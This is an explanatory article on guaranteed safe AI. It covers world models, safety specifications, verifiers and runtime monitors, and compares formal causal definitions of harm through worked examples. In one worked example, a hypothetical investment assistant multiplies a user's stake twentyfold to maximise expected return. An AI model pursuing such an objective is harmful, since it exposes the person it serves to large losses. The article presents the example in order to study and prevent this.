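# Formal definitions of harm as safety specifications for guaranteed safe AI

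## What would a proof that an AI system causes no harm consist of?

Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Developers mostly judge a system by testing it on a large but finite set of prompts, or by asking skilled people to provoke it into misbehaving, and they release it if it fails rarely enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes something closer to the safety engineering behind aircraft and railways. Developers would write a mathematical description of the world in which the system will act, specify which effects on that world are acceptable, and prove that the system will cause only those effects, or that the probability of it causing any others is at most some small value.

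A proof that an AI system causes no harm would combine a model of the world with a definition of harm formal enough for a computer program to check the proof. It would conclude with a statement such as "in this model, the probability that the system harms anyone is below one in a million". Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, proposed what they describe as the first formal definition of harm using causal models, which are mathematical descriptions of what causes what. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) proposed a competing definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*.

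### The three components

David Dalrymple also wrote *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the founding plan of a research programme on GS AI at ARIA, a British funding agency. (ARIA has since turned the programme's applied work towards cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page.) Dalrymple explains in the plan that testing can reveal faults, but a test that finds none shows rather little, because users can write prompts that the testers never tried and can chain a model's outputs together in ways that nobody anticipated. Dalrymple would prefer a bound on the probability of unsafe behaviour that holds for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones. A proof can cover an infinite family, which sampling cannot, provided that the family is a mathematical object.

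A proof that an AI system causes no harm would require three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is the procedure for determining how far the system satisfies the specification in the world model.

Let π be the system's policy, its rule for choosing an action a in a state of the world s. The world model W takes a state and an action and returns W(s, a), a set of probability distributions over what comes next. The specification φ takes the policy and the world model and returns a score φ(π, W) between 0 and 1. The verifier computes that score, or a bound on it. If a higher score means safer, the guarantee has the form φ(π, W) ≥ 1 − ε, where ε is the risk people have decided to accept.

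W returns a set of distributions because a single distribution often can't express what modellers don't know. They may know that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees but have no grounds for assigning probabilities to the values below that. The set contains every distribution consistent with what they know, and a cautious specification scores the policy by the worst of them.

Suppose a delivery robot's world model puts the chance of a collision on any one trip between 0 and 1 in 1,000, whatever happened on earlier trips. If the specification is "no collision", the verifier can certify a score of 0.999 for a single trip. For a hundred trips, the worst-case score is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 0.905. This accumulation of uncertainty is one reason *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows for guarantees that cover only a fixed period, after which the system shuts down or switches to a safe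 mode unless someone verifies it again.

Finding the proof may be very hard, and Dalrymple plans to have AI systems do it. One adapted model helps people build the world model and the specification, another searches for proofs, and a training process produces a controller that is easy to verify. Nobody has to trust the AI that searches, because it must produce a *certificate*, a record detailed enough for a very simple program to check, and people can verify that program by hand. A typical certificate would establish that if condition A holds at one time, the probability of condition B at a later time lies within a stated range. The strongest kind gives a sound upper bound, a computed figure that the true probability in the world model cannot exceed. Dalrymple would also accept weaker evidence, including estimates that are sure to be right only in the limit of unlimited computation.

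### What "verified" can mean for a world model

A proof that φ(π, W) ≥ 1 − ε is a theorem about the model W, so it applies to a real street or hospital only to the extent that W describes that setting accurately. Roboticists who use formal methods already face this limit. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), on AI agents in physical settings, notes that such guarantees are precise but hold only relative to the specification and a model of the system.

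What such a proof establishes depends heavily on what it means to verify a world model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues arrange the possibilities on a scale. Low on the scale are black-box simulators, neural networks trained on data that give predictions without reasons. Verifying one means checking that its predictions fit some data. Further up are causal models proposed by a machine-learning system, which researchers can test by checking whether the system gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature. Higher still are causal models explicit enough for human experts to audit in full. Near the top are models that come with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the fundamental laws of physics, though such a proof is hard to imagine for a model of a hospital ward.

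The low end of the scale is a poor basis for a claim about harm. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish a world model's safety, since errors can also enter through observations, memory, evaluation and feedback. World models written by language models face a more basic difficulty, because realistic applications have no true model to compare them with, as *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) points out. Some researchers are working on the middle of the scale. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods that learn a world model together with a measure of how much distortion its simplifications introduce.

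Proponents of GS AI reply that a world model need not be exact. If the set W(s, a) contains the true distribution over what comes next for every state and action, then a bound the verifier proves for the worst case also holds in reality, because reality is one of the cases covered by the bound. Researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the approach, emphasizes that the model must be accurate, in the sense that everything it implies is true, but can be arbitrarily vague about the rest.

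The vaguest possible model, the set of all distributions, is a sound over-approximation of anything, but the worst-case probability of harm in it is 1. Proponents need a set wide enough to contain the true distribution and narrow enough to yield a useful bound. One commenter beneath the essay, who had attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was drafted, called the claim that such models are feasible "risible". Another asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. That question matters more for harm than for most specifications, because a system that talks to people can hurt them through what they come to believe.

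The essay illustrates a workable abstraction with a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to simulate, and a model with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But the essay concedes that nobody had certified how far the springs could differ from the rubber. The robot is evidence that rough models can be useful, which few people doubt, but not that anyone can prove them sound.

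The proposals therefore include a runtime monitor, a program that compares incoming data with the world model and hands control to a more conservative backup when the two diverge. The same commenter thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless" if one really had a guarantee. This seems too quick, because the theorem has the form "if the world is as W describes, then the risk is at most ε", and the monitor checks whether that condition holds. It has to detect a divergence before anyone gets hurt.

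### Why choose harm as the specification?

Some useful properties of an AI system concern only its inputs and outputs. An image classifier, for example, is robust if small changes to a picture leave its label unchanged. Dalrymple argues that physical safety is different, because whether a controller's output is dangerous depends on what that output causes in the environment. A specification of physical safety therefore has to refer to events in the environment, and harm is the kind of event people have in mind.

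Harm is also a more general specification than a list of forbidden states. Engineers can list the states a power grid should avoid, such as overloaded lines, but no one can do this in advance for a general-purpose assistant, which may write software and answer questions about medication on the same day. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues suggest that a definition of harm and a definition of causation would together turn "the system does not cause harm" into a formal property that is true or false of a given policy in a given model.

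*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades specifications, as it does world models, on a scale. The scale for specifications runs from having none to completely encoding everything people want in every context. A general definition of harm would rank high, but below the complete encoding, because it covers only what makes people worse off. It would still be more ambitious than what defenders of the approach usually promise. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* expects most specifications to define which states a system may enter in one particular context.

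Beckers and colleagues also argue for a definition on the grounds that autonomous systems, unlike people, cannot fall back on an informal understanding of harm when they must avoid it. The law will not supply a definition. The proposal for the European Union's AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and the European Commission recorded that stakeholders thought it important to define the term.

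Using software to translate a definition of harm from ordinary language into a formal specification is risky. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that such translations tend to have correct syntax but the wrong meaning, so a proof based on one may give false assurance. People can at least see what a definition covers if researchers have published and debated it.

A specification that forbids injuries instead of harm can fail to distinguish better policies from worse ones, as an example from Beckers and colleagues shows. A self-driving car detects a stationary vehicle ahead on a highway. It could alert its driver, Bob, but the alert would give him ten seconds to react and the crash is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob is hurt. Had it done nothing, both drivers would have suffered much worse injuries. Both swerving and doing nothing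 violate the specification "nobody gets injured", so a verifier cannot use it to choose between them. Whether the car harmed Bob depends on what else could have happened to him, so a proof about harm needs a world model that includes those alternatives.

### Structural causal models

Both definitions of harm rest on *structural causal models*. Such a model consists of variables linked by equations. The values of the background variables come from outside the model, and the equations fix the values of all the others. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a forest fire as an example. It has three variables besides the background: MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match and 0 otherwise, L is 1 if lightning strikes, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. The background variable is a pair of digits (i, j), and the equations are

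MD = i
L = j
FF = max(L, MD)

The last equation describes a dry forest, in which either the match or the lightning is enough to start the fire. In a wet forest that burns only when both occur, the equation would be FF = min(L, MD).

These equations are directional. L and MD determine FF, but setting the forest on fire with a flamethrower would not cause a lightning strike. The equations are also deterministic, so as long as they contain no loops, the value of the pair (i, j) determines the values of all the other variables. A *context* is one full setting of the background variables, and all the randomness in the model comes from a probability distribution over contexts.

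An *intervention* replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others alone. To find out what happens if someone takes away the arsonist's matches, delete MD = i, write MD = 0, and solve again. Suppose, to have some numbers, that the arsonist drops a match on half of all nights and that lightning strikes on one night in ten, independently. For the dry forest the model then gives:

| Context (match, lightning) | Probability | What happens | What happens if MD is set to 0 |
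|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.45 | no fire | no fire |
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | fire | no fire |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | fire | fire |
| (1, 1) | 0.05 | fire | fire |

Reading down the last column gives the effect of the intervention. The forest burns with probability 0.10, against 0.55 if nobody interferes.

Reading across a row gives a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened in the same context had one thing been different. The actual context is usually unknown, so the calculation takes three steps, which *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes. Abduction uses the evidence to update the probabilities of the contexts, action makes the intervention, and prediction solves the equations again with the updated probabilities.

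If rangers find a burnt forest and a spent match, the evidence fits two contexts, (1, 0) and (1, 1), with updated probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With MD set to 0, the forest survives only in (1, 0), so the probability that this fire would not have happened without the match is 0.9. Statisticians call this the probability of necessity. In the wet forest, the same evidence leaves only the context (1, 1), so the probability of necessity is 1.

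The answer therefore depends on the equations as well as the evidence. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge in *Causes and Explanations* that a causal claim is true or false relative to a particular model, and that two closely related models can give different answers about whether one event caused another. They think the argument should be about whose model represents the world better. For GS AI, this means a proof about harm depends more on the world model than a proof about collisions does.

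### What will happen, and what would have happened

If the rangers in the dry forest also find a tree split by lightning, only the context (1, 1) is left, and the forest would certainly have burned even without the match. A forecast for a night without matches would still put the chance of fire at 0.10. The forecast and the counterfactual concern the same forest and the same intervention, but the forecast averages over all possible nights, while the counterfactual is about the particular night that occurred.

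When a simulator produces convincing pictures, it is easy to confuse a prediction with a counterfactual. Developers of driving world models, which generate video of the road ahead for a chosen manoeuvre, have often said that these models can show what would have happened. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests that claim. In one of its cases, a car approaches an intersection and a red car comes out of a side street. The question is what the camera would have recorded if the driver had accelerated. The usual method gives the world model the footage from before the red car appeared, H, and the alternative action, a′, then samples the resulting video, Y, from p(Y | H, a′). The counterfactual is p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺), which also conditions on the rest of the recording, F⁺, the only part that contains the red car.

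Ordinary driving can't show what would have happened after a different manoeuvre, because each situation occurs only once. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a simulator, CARLA, in which they could run the same world twice with different manoeuvres. They tested two world models of different design, and the direct predictions of both failed to match the rerun. In the intersection case, the red car was missing. The results improved substantially when they carried the recorded evidence over into the new camera view and had the same models fill in the gaps. The experiment covers only periods about as long as a driver's reaction time, with other road users following fixed paths. Over longer periods, those road users would respond to the manoeuvre, which would make the counterfactual harder to work out.

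The distinction settles what a no-harm proof has to contain. Dalrymple's example of a specification puts an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. One way to write it is

P(injured if the AI acts, and uninjured if the AI does nothing) ≤ ε

The probability of injury if the AI acts is a *single-world quantity*, because it depends on the outcomes of one action at a time. The probability in the formula is a *cross-world quantity*. It depends on the joint distribution of one case's outcomes under two different actions, and no one ever observes both outcomes. Richens and colleagues stress that outcome statistics alone do not determine cross-world quantities, whereas a structural causal model lets us calculate them by adding up the probabilities of the relevant contexts.

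In the formal definition of GS AI, however, the world model returns a distribution over what follows each state and action. This is a *transition model*, which contains no contexts. Anyone proving that a real system satisfies Dalrymple's example has to add structural equations to the model or show that the proof doesn't need them.

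## How does the counterfactual definition measure harm?

Richens and colleagues use a world model that does contain structural equations to formalise the *counterfactual comparative account* of harm, an idea from moral philosophy. On this account, as Hanna states it in *Harm* (2015), an event harms someone overall if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur. A thief who takes $50 from you harms you because you would otherwise still have it. Purshouse, in *A Defence of the Counterfactual Account of Harm*, calls this the dominant theory and names Joel Feinberg as its most famous proponent. In the version that Peet and Pitcovski discuss in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (2022), the size of the harm depends on how much worse off the event leaves the person.

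The phrase "closest possible world" is vague. Adam Wingårdh argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most ordinary cases of harm, there is no truth about whether the victim would have been better off. Within a structural causal model, there is always an answer, because the closest world is the same context with one equation replaced.

Richens and colleagues make one change to the account. They compare the action with a *default*, which the person measuring the harm has to specify, rather than with what would have happened if the agent had not acted. The default might be a placebo for a medicine, or standard clinical practice for a negligent doctor. Critics dispute how to choose the default, but the formula is the same for any choice.

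### The formula

Measuring harm takes a structural causal model, a default action ā and a utility function U, which assigns a number to how well off the affected person is. U represents that person's preferences, and the AI system may be pursuing something else entirely. Let a be the action the system took, y the outcome, and x whatever the action could not influence, such as a patient's medical history. The harm is

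h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have produced in the same case. The difference U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y) is how much better off the person would have been with y*. Taking the maximum with 0 discards the alternatives in which she would have been worse off, so they cannot offset the others. The probability in front weights each y* by how likely it is, given what actually happened, and the three steps of abduction, action and prediction supply it. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit, b.

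Before the system acts, nobody knows y, so the expected harm averages h over the possible outcomes:

E[h | a, x] = Σ P(y | a, x) × h(a, x, y)

A proof about a system's future behaviour would have to bound the expected harm. If U is 1 for an uninjured person and 0 for an injured one, and the default is to do nothing, the expected harm is exactly the probability in Dalrymple's example of a specification. With finer-grained utilities, it combines frequency and severity, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 units counts the same as the certain loss of one. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two by defining a harm rate, the proportion of people an action leaves worse off, and a harm value, their expected loss, and a specification could limit either.

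Richens and colleagues then prove a theorem that connects harm with ordinary expected utility:

E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x] = E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x]

The proof uses the fact that max{0, z} − max{0, −z} = z for any number z. Let z be the utility a person gains in one context from a instead of ā. Then benefit minus harm in that context is z, and the average of z over contexts is the average utility of a minus that of ā.

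The right-hand side is a single-world quantity, since each average involves one action. Benefit and harm are both cross-world quantities, but equal amounts of them cancel in the subtraction, so a change of policy that increases both equally doesn't change expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between helping people without hurting anyone and helping more people while hurting some, if the extra benefit equals the harm.

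### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

The standard example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Under treatment 1, half of the uncured 40% recover on their own, so both treatments have a recovery rate of 80%.

To calculate the harm, Richens and colleagues build a model with three independent background variables. A patient is robust, meaning able to recover without treatment, with probability 0.5. She is resistant to treatment 1 with probability 0.4 and allergic to treatment 2 with probability 0.2. Untreated patients recover if they are robust. Patients on treatment 1 recover if they are robust or not resistant, and patients on treatment 2 recover if they are not allergic. With utility 1 for recovery, 0 for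 death and no treatment as the default, the model gives:

| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of recovery | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Recovers, but would have died untreated (expected benefit) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Dies, but would have recovered untreated (expected harm) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Everyone who dies after treatment 1 was resistant and not robust, so the disease would have killed them anyway. Half of those who die after treatment 2 were robust. The harm for a patient who has died is therefore 0 after treatment 1 and 0.5 after treatment 2. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, and the expected harm shows a reason for this preference that the recovery rates cannot.

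The figure of 0.1 depends on allergy and robustness being independent. If only robust patients had the allergy, the harm would be 0.2, and if only non-robust patients had it, the harm would be 0. The recovery rates would be the same in all three cases.

The zeros in the first column don't depend on the numbers chosen, because the default never causes harm compared with itself. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object in *Quantifying Harm* (2022) that a doctor who treats nobody would then harm nobody.

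Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients but has an expected harm of only 0.1, because the formula counts no harm when the treatment kills someone whom the disease would have killed anyway. For cases like this, Richens and colleagues offer a path-specific version of the definition, which holds some of the action's side effects fixed. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, who has $2, and this stops a better thief, Eve, from stealing both dollars. Under the basic formula, Alice has done no harm, since Bob would otherwise have had nothing. The path-specific version holds fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing, so Bob would have had $2 without Alice's theft, and the harm is $1.

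They use the path-specific version for the theft, but not for a case in which Alice shoots a captive to spare him death by torture, although the two cases have identical equations. The causal model therefore doesn't contain the grounds for choosing a version, and someone has to decide which one fits. This is tolerable when people judge a single case after the fact, but more awkward for a specification, which has to settle the choice in advance for every situation the system might meet.

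### Putting a price on harm

To make an agent care about harm, Richens and colleagues replace the utility U with a *harm-penalised utility*:

V = U − λh

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. At λ = 0 the agent maximises expected utility. At higher values it accepts an extra unit of expected harm only if it gains at least 1 + λ extra units of expected benefit. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7, which breaks the tie.

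An investment example shows how harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. Alice puts $80 into the stock market and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

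An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. A standard remedy in finance is to subtract the variance of the return, multiplied by a weight w. The clever trade then scores 110 − 10,000w, because it leaves the market's variance in place, and cancelling scores 80. The trade beats cancelling only if w is below 0.003, but enlarging the investment then scores higher than both. Once w passes about 0.0031, the assistant cancels, so no value of w makes it choose the clever trade and gain the free $10.

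A variance penalty counts market swings against the assistant even though it didn't cause them, whereas expected harm excludes them by comparing returns within the same context. The clever trade leaves Alice $10 better off in every context, so its harm is zero. Cancelling has an expected harm of about $51, because the market would often have returned more than $80. A harm-averse assistant therefore never cancels, whatever its λ.

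The assistant may still gamble, though. Multiplying the investment by 20 has an expected harm of about $158 and an expected return of $2,000, and the assistant prefers it to the clever trade until λ reaches about 11.9. Even with λ = 10, it would expose Alice to twentyfold losses. The penalty weighs harm against gain but doesn't limit harm, so it is a poor substitute for a safety specification. A specification could require E[h] to stay below, say, one dollar, which would rule out the twentyfold gamble however large the expected gain.

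### Objectives that depend only on outcomes

A designer who knew about the clever trade in advance could reward it, and one who knew about the allergy could penalise deaths after treatment 2, both without using counterfactuals. Richens and colleagues argue that such fixes fail when the environment changes, and prove two theorems to that effect.

An action is strictly harmful, or needlessly harmful, if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An agent that maximises expected harm-penalised utility with any positive λ never takes such an action, because switching to the less harmful alternative would raise its score. The theorems concern *factual objectives*, which are averages of a score J(a, x, y) that depends on the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome. Most rewards in machine learning have this form, including those learned from human feedback.

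Both theorems assume *outcome dependence*, which means that for any two of the actions in question, the best outcome under either is better for the person than the worst outcome under the other. This is a weak condition. In the medical example, it would fail if patients preferred dying with treatment to surviving without it.

By Theorem 3, if the default and one other action satisfy the condition, some change in how outcomes depend on actions would make maximising the person's own utility needlessly harmful. This result is weaker than it sounds, because an action that maximises expected utility can be needlessly harmful only if another action ties with it exactly. A rule for breaking ties in favour of less harm would therefore deal with the problem. Near-ties are more common in practice, and the dose study below is about one.

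By Theorem 4, if the default and two other actions satisfy the condition, then for any factual objective J there is a change in the environment after which maximising J is needlessly harmful. For example, the two treatments could be given to a second population in which the hidden facts are reversed, so that treatment 1 kills robust patients as often as the rest and treatment 2 fails only patients who would have died anyway. The recovery rates are still 50%, 80% and 80%, so J has the same average for each treatment in both populations. An agent choosing between the treatments will therefore make the same choice in both, and in one of them that choice is needlessly harmful. Retraining the agent after the change doesn't help, because the new data look the same as the old.

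Having clinicians penalise harmful treatments during training would not be enough either. They could penalise every death from an allergic reaction, but they could not tell from a patient's chart whether she would have lived without treatment. A verifier with only a transition model also could not tell the two populations apart.

Theorem 4 requires that the agent cannot fall back on the default action. An objective that rewards only the default action is never needlessly harmful, because the default has zero harm by definition, but a system with that objective would be of little use. The theorem proves that a bad change is possible for each objective. It does not establish how often real environments change in that way.

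The same gap between statistics and counterfactuals limits what people can learn from an AI system's behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) apply the definition of harm to a system's internal model of the world. They prove that when a system has correctly learned the effect of each of its actions, its behaviour alone does not reveal how much harm it expects those actions to cause. To find out, observers would have to inspect the system's model or build one themselves. Bellot and colleagues take this as support for proposals such as GS AI that rely on explicit world models.

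### Choosing a dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues tried their method on a real decision, the daily dose of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. They took the relation between dose and improvement from Crippa and Orsini (2016), in *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*, who had pooled five placebo-controlled trials. The trials measured symptoms on a scale of 30 items, each scored from 1 to 7. The fitted model is

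y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

where a is the dose in milligrams a day, y is the improvement in symptoms, f is a smooth curve that lets the effect level off, and ε is noise. In the causal version, θ₁ and θ₂ are random, with means 0.937 and −1.156 and variances 0.03 and 0.10. Utility is the improvement y and the default is a dose of zero. The noise ε is the same with and without the drug, so it cancels, and harm occurs when the values of θ₁ and θ₂ make the drug worse than nothing.

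With no harm aversion, the best dose is 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the strongest aversion they tried, it falls to 17.3 mg. They consider such a large value appropriate because medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm. Near its peak, the treatment effect barely changes with dose, while the expected harm is still rising steeply, so lowering the dose reduces harm much more than it reduces the effect. Giving up 0.2% of the effect halves the expected harm, and giving up 2% removes 90% of it. By their formula, the 90% reduction comes at a dose of about 16.3 mg.

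These percentages correspond to small absolute changes. With the published parameters, the formula gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points at 19.3 mg, compared with an average improvement of 10.4 points. The 90% reduction therefore lowers expected harm by less than 0.005 points, while the 2% loss of effect is about 0.2 points.

A more serious problem is that the variances 0.03 and 0.10 in Crippa and Orsini describe uncertainty about the average curve, which would shrink with more trials, rather than how much patients differ from one another. The calculated harm is therefore closer to the risk that the drug is worse than placebo on average than to the expected loss of patients whom it makes worse. Richens and colleagues also treat θ₁ and θ₂ as independent for simplicity, although the original estimates have a strong negative correlation. Including this correlation reduces the standard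 deviation of the effect at 19.3 mg from 3.9 points to about 1.7, and the calculated harm practically disappears. The utility function omits side effects, which are an obvious reason to prefer a lower dose.

*Antipsychotic dose and efficacy for acute schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Furukawa, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has since revised the dose-response curve. It pooled 12 trials of aripiprazole with 3,228 participants and estimated that 10.2 mg a day achieves 95% of the maximum effect, compared with nearly 15 mg on the older curve. This difference is more than twice as large as the change in dose from the strongest harm aversion, although the paper also found that the dose at which the effect levels off was sensitive to the curve-fitting method.

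The study shows that expected harm is easy to compute with a simple model and can change a decision. It cannot show that the model describes the patients correctly, and the definition provides no way to check this. Richens and colleagues assume that the person calculating harm knows the structural causal model, and that no unobserved variable influences both the action and the outcome. They concede that people are unlikely to know the model in complex domains, and suggest using an upper bound on the harm instead.

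## How does the causal definition decide whether an action harmed someone?

Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb one of two camps that stand close together. One holds refugees and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees, but the drone cannot tell which is which. It bombs the refugees. They would have died anyway, so their counterfactual harm is zero if the default is to do nothing, yet it seems clear that the drone harmed them.

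This is a case of *preemption*, in which one event brings about an outcome that a second event would otherwise have brought about. Preemption is a problem for theories of causation as well as theories of harm, and Beckers and colleagues borrow a remedy from the work on causation. They build on the philosopher Bontly's proposal that an event harms someone if it, rather than some alternative, causes a state of affairs that is worse for her than a contrasting one. They define *causal harm* by expressing this idea in structural causal models and adding the condition that the outcome must also be worse than a default.

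### Actual causation

The definition adds three things to a structural causal model: an outcome variable O, a utility function u that gives each value of O a number between 0 and 1, and a *default utility* d, below which an outcome can count as harm. O combines everything that matters to the person, because Beckers and colleagues do not want to analyse how one part of an outcome affects another.

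They also need a definition of *actual causation*, the relation between one particular event and another, such as this match and this fire. They adapt Halpern's definition so that it compares the event with an alternative. In a given context, X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′ if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and O = o both happen.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of variables such that, if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values, the outcome would have been o′, which differs from o.
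- **AC3.** No smaller part of X meets the same conditions.

AC3 keeps irrelevant details out of the cause. If an arsonist whistles while dropping a match, only dropping the match counts as the cause of the fire. AC3 holds automatically when X is a single variable, such as one action of an AI system.

AC2 is the main test of whether the event caused the outcome. If W is empty, it is the ordinary but-for test, which is met if the outcome would have been different without the event. With a non-empty W, we can test the event's effect while holding a backup cause inactive, as it actually was.

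An example from the philosopher Ben Bradley shows the difference. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. It would have killed him if he had still been alive. Let H be 1 if he has a heart attack, C be 1 if someone fires the cannonball at him, S be 1 if his heart stops, K be 1 if the cannonball kills him and D be 1 if he dies. The equations are

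S = H
K = 1 if C = 1 and S = 0, otherwise 0
D = max(S, K)

In the actual context, H and C are both 1, so S = 1, K = 0 and D = 1. Without the heart attack, S would be 0, K would be 1 and Batman would still be dead, so the but-for test fails. But if we include K in W and hold it at its actual value of 0, setting H to 0 gives D = 0. AC2 therefore holds, and the heart attack caused his death.

The comparison involves a strange situation in which a cannonball hits a living man and doesn't kill him. This is acceptable for deciding what killed Batman, rather than how he could have survived, but it causes more trouble for deciding what a system should do.

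The result also depends on including the variables S and K. In a coarser model with the single equation D = max(H, C), no choice of W makes the heart attack or the cannonball a cause by itself, because H and C are both actually 1. The two together cause the death, and Beckers and colleagues call each one part of a cause. The same is true of the match and the lightning in the dry forest. Under a specification that covers only a system's own action, if two systems did something fatal to the same person at the same moment, neither action would therefore count as harming her.

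### The conditions for harm

With causation defined, X = x harms a person in a context if there are an alternative x′ and an outcome o′ that satisfy two conditions:

- **H1.** The actual outcome is worse than the default: u(o) < d.
- **H2.** X = x rather than X = x′ causes o rather than o′, and o is worse for the person: u(o) < u(o′).

The action *strictly harms* her if the same alternative also satisfies a third:

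- **H3.** The person would not have ended up worse off under the alternative: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would have happened if X had been x′ and every other variable had followed its equation.

H1 separates harming people from failing to do them a favour, provided the chosen default is reasonable. Under H2, an action doesn't count as harmful if no alternative would have led to a better outcome. Suppose surgery can give a patient only temporary relief from an incurable disease, and the default is full health. After a successful operation, her health is still below the default, and the operation caused her present state, but it didn't harm her because the alternatives were worse.

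Let Batman's utility be 1 if he is alive and 0 if he is dead, with a default of 1. The heart attack satisfies H1 and H2, and it satisfies H3 because he would also have died without it, so it strictly harmed him. The drone strictly harmed the refugees for the same reason, if being killed by the bombing and being killed by the rebels have the same utility.

Beckers and colleagues show that actual causation can make strict harm differ from a plain comparison of outcomes only when the person's utility is exactly the same in the actual outcome and under the alternative. If she would have been better off under the alternative, H2 and H3 both hold whenever H1 does. If she would have been worse off, H3 fails. Suppose the rebels would have killed the refugees slightly more painfully than the bomb did. The drone would still have harmed them, but no longer strictly.

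### The car and the fence

The self-driving car that steers Bob into a safety fence has a similar structure, because hitting the fence preempts hitting the stationary car. Let C be 1 if there is a stationary car ahead. F is 1 if Bob's car steers into the fence and 0 if it does nothing. FH and CH record whether it hits the fence or the other car. O is Bob's outcome and also his utility: 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 for the injury at the fence and 0 for the worse injury. The equations are

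F = C
FH = F
CH = 1 if C = 1 and FH = 0, otherwise 0
O = 0.5 if FH = 1, 0 if FH = 0 and CH = 1, and 1 if both are 0

With C = 1, the car hits the fence and O is 0.5. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, H1 holds. The test for H2 sets F to 0 and keeps CH at its actual value of 0. Bob then hits nothing and O is 1, so steering into the fence harmed him. The test for H3 also sets F to 0 but lets CH follow its equation. Bob then hits the stationary car and O is 0, which is worse than 0.5. H3 fails, so the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him.

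The manufacturer can use this result to argue that the car was justified. Had the car done nothing, it would have strictly harmed Bob, because steering into the fence would have been better for him. Beckers and colleagues point out that whenever an action harms someone without strictly harming her, the alternative would have strictly harmed her. A specification against strict harm therefore rules out doing nothing but allows steering into the fence. The requirement that "nobody gets injured" could not distinguish between the two manoeuvres, and a specification against harm of any kind rules out both.

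Bob disagrees, claiming that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury. To represent his view, let F take a third value, 2, for alerting the driver, and let O be 1 when F is 2. Steering into the fence also satisfies H3 when compared with this alternative, so it strictly harmed him.

The car did the same thing and Bob suffered the same injury in both models, but the verdict changed because one model has an additional option. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle whether Bob is right, and consider it an advantage that the model shows exactly where he and the manufacturer disagree. In a proof about an AI system, however, the list of options is a critical part of the world model, because a developer who leaves out "alert the driver" can prove that steering into the fence never strictly harms anyone.

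Including an option in the model can be as contentious as leaving one out. In another of their examples, Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a fast-moving river. The rescue can count as harmful only if the model includes a way of pulling Betty out without breaking her arm, and reasonable people may disagree about whether there was one.

### The amount of harm

*Quantifying Harm* extends the definition from a verdict to an amount:

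QH = max over (x′, o′) of max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

The outer maximum covers every pair for which X = x rather than X = x′ causes o rather than o′. If no such pair exists, the harm is 0. Otherwise, the harm is how far the person falls short of the default or the best contrasting outcome, whichever is lower. Bob's harm at the fence is min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5.

The minimum excludes losses that the agent could not have prevented. Suppose a waiter can expect a tip of $20, each dollar is worth 0.01 units of utility, and a customer has only $5 in her wallet. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, not 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19.

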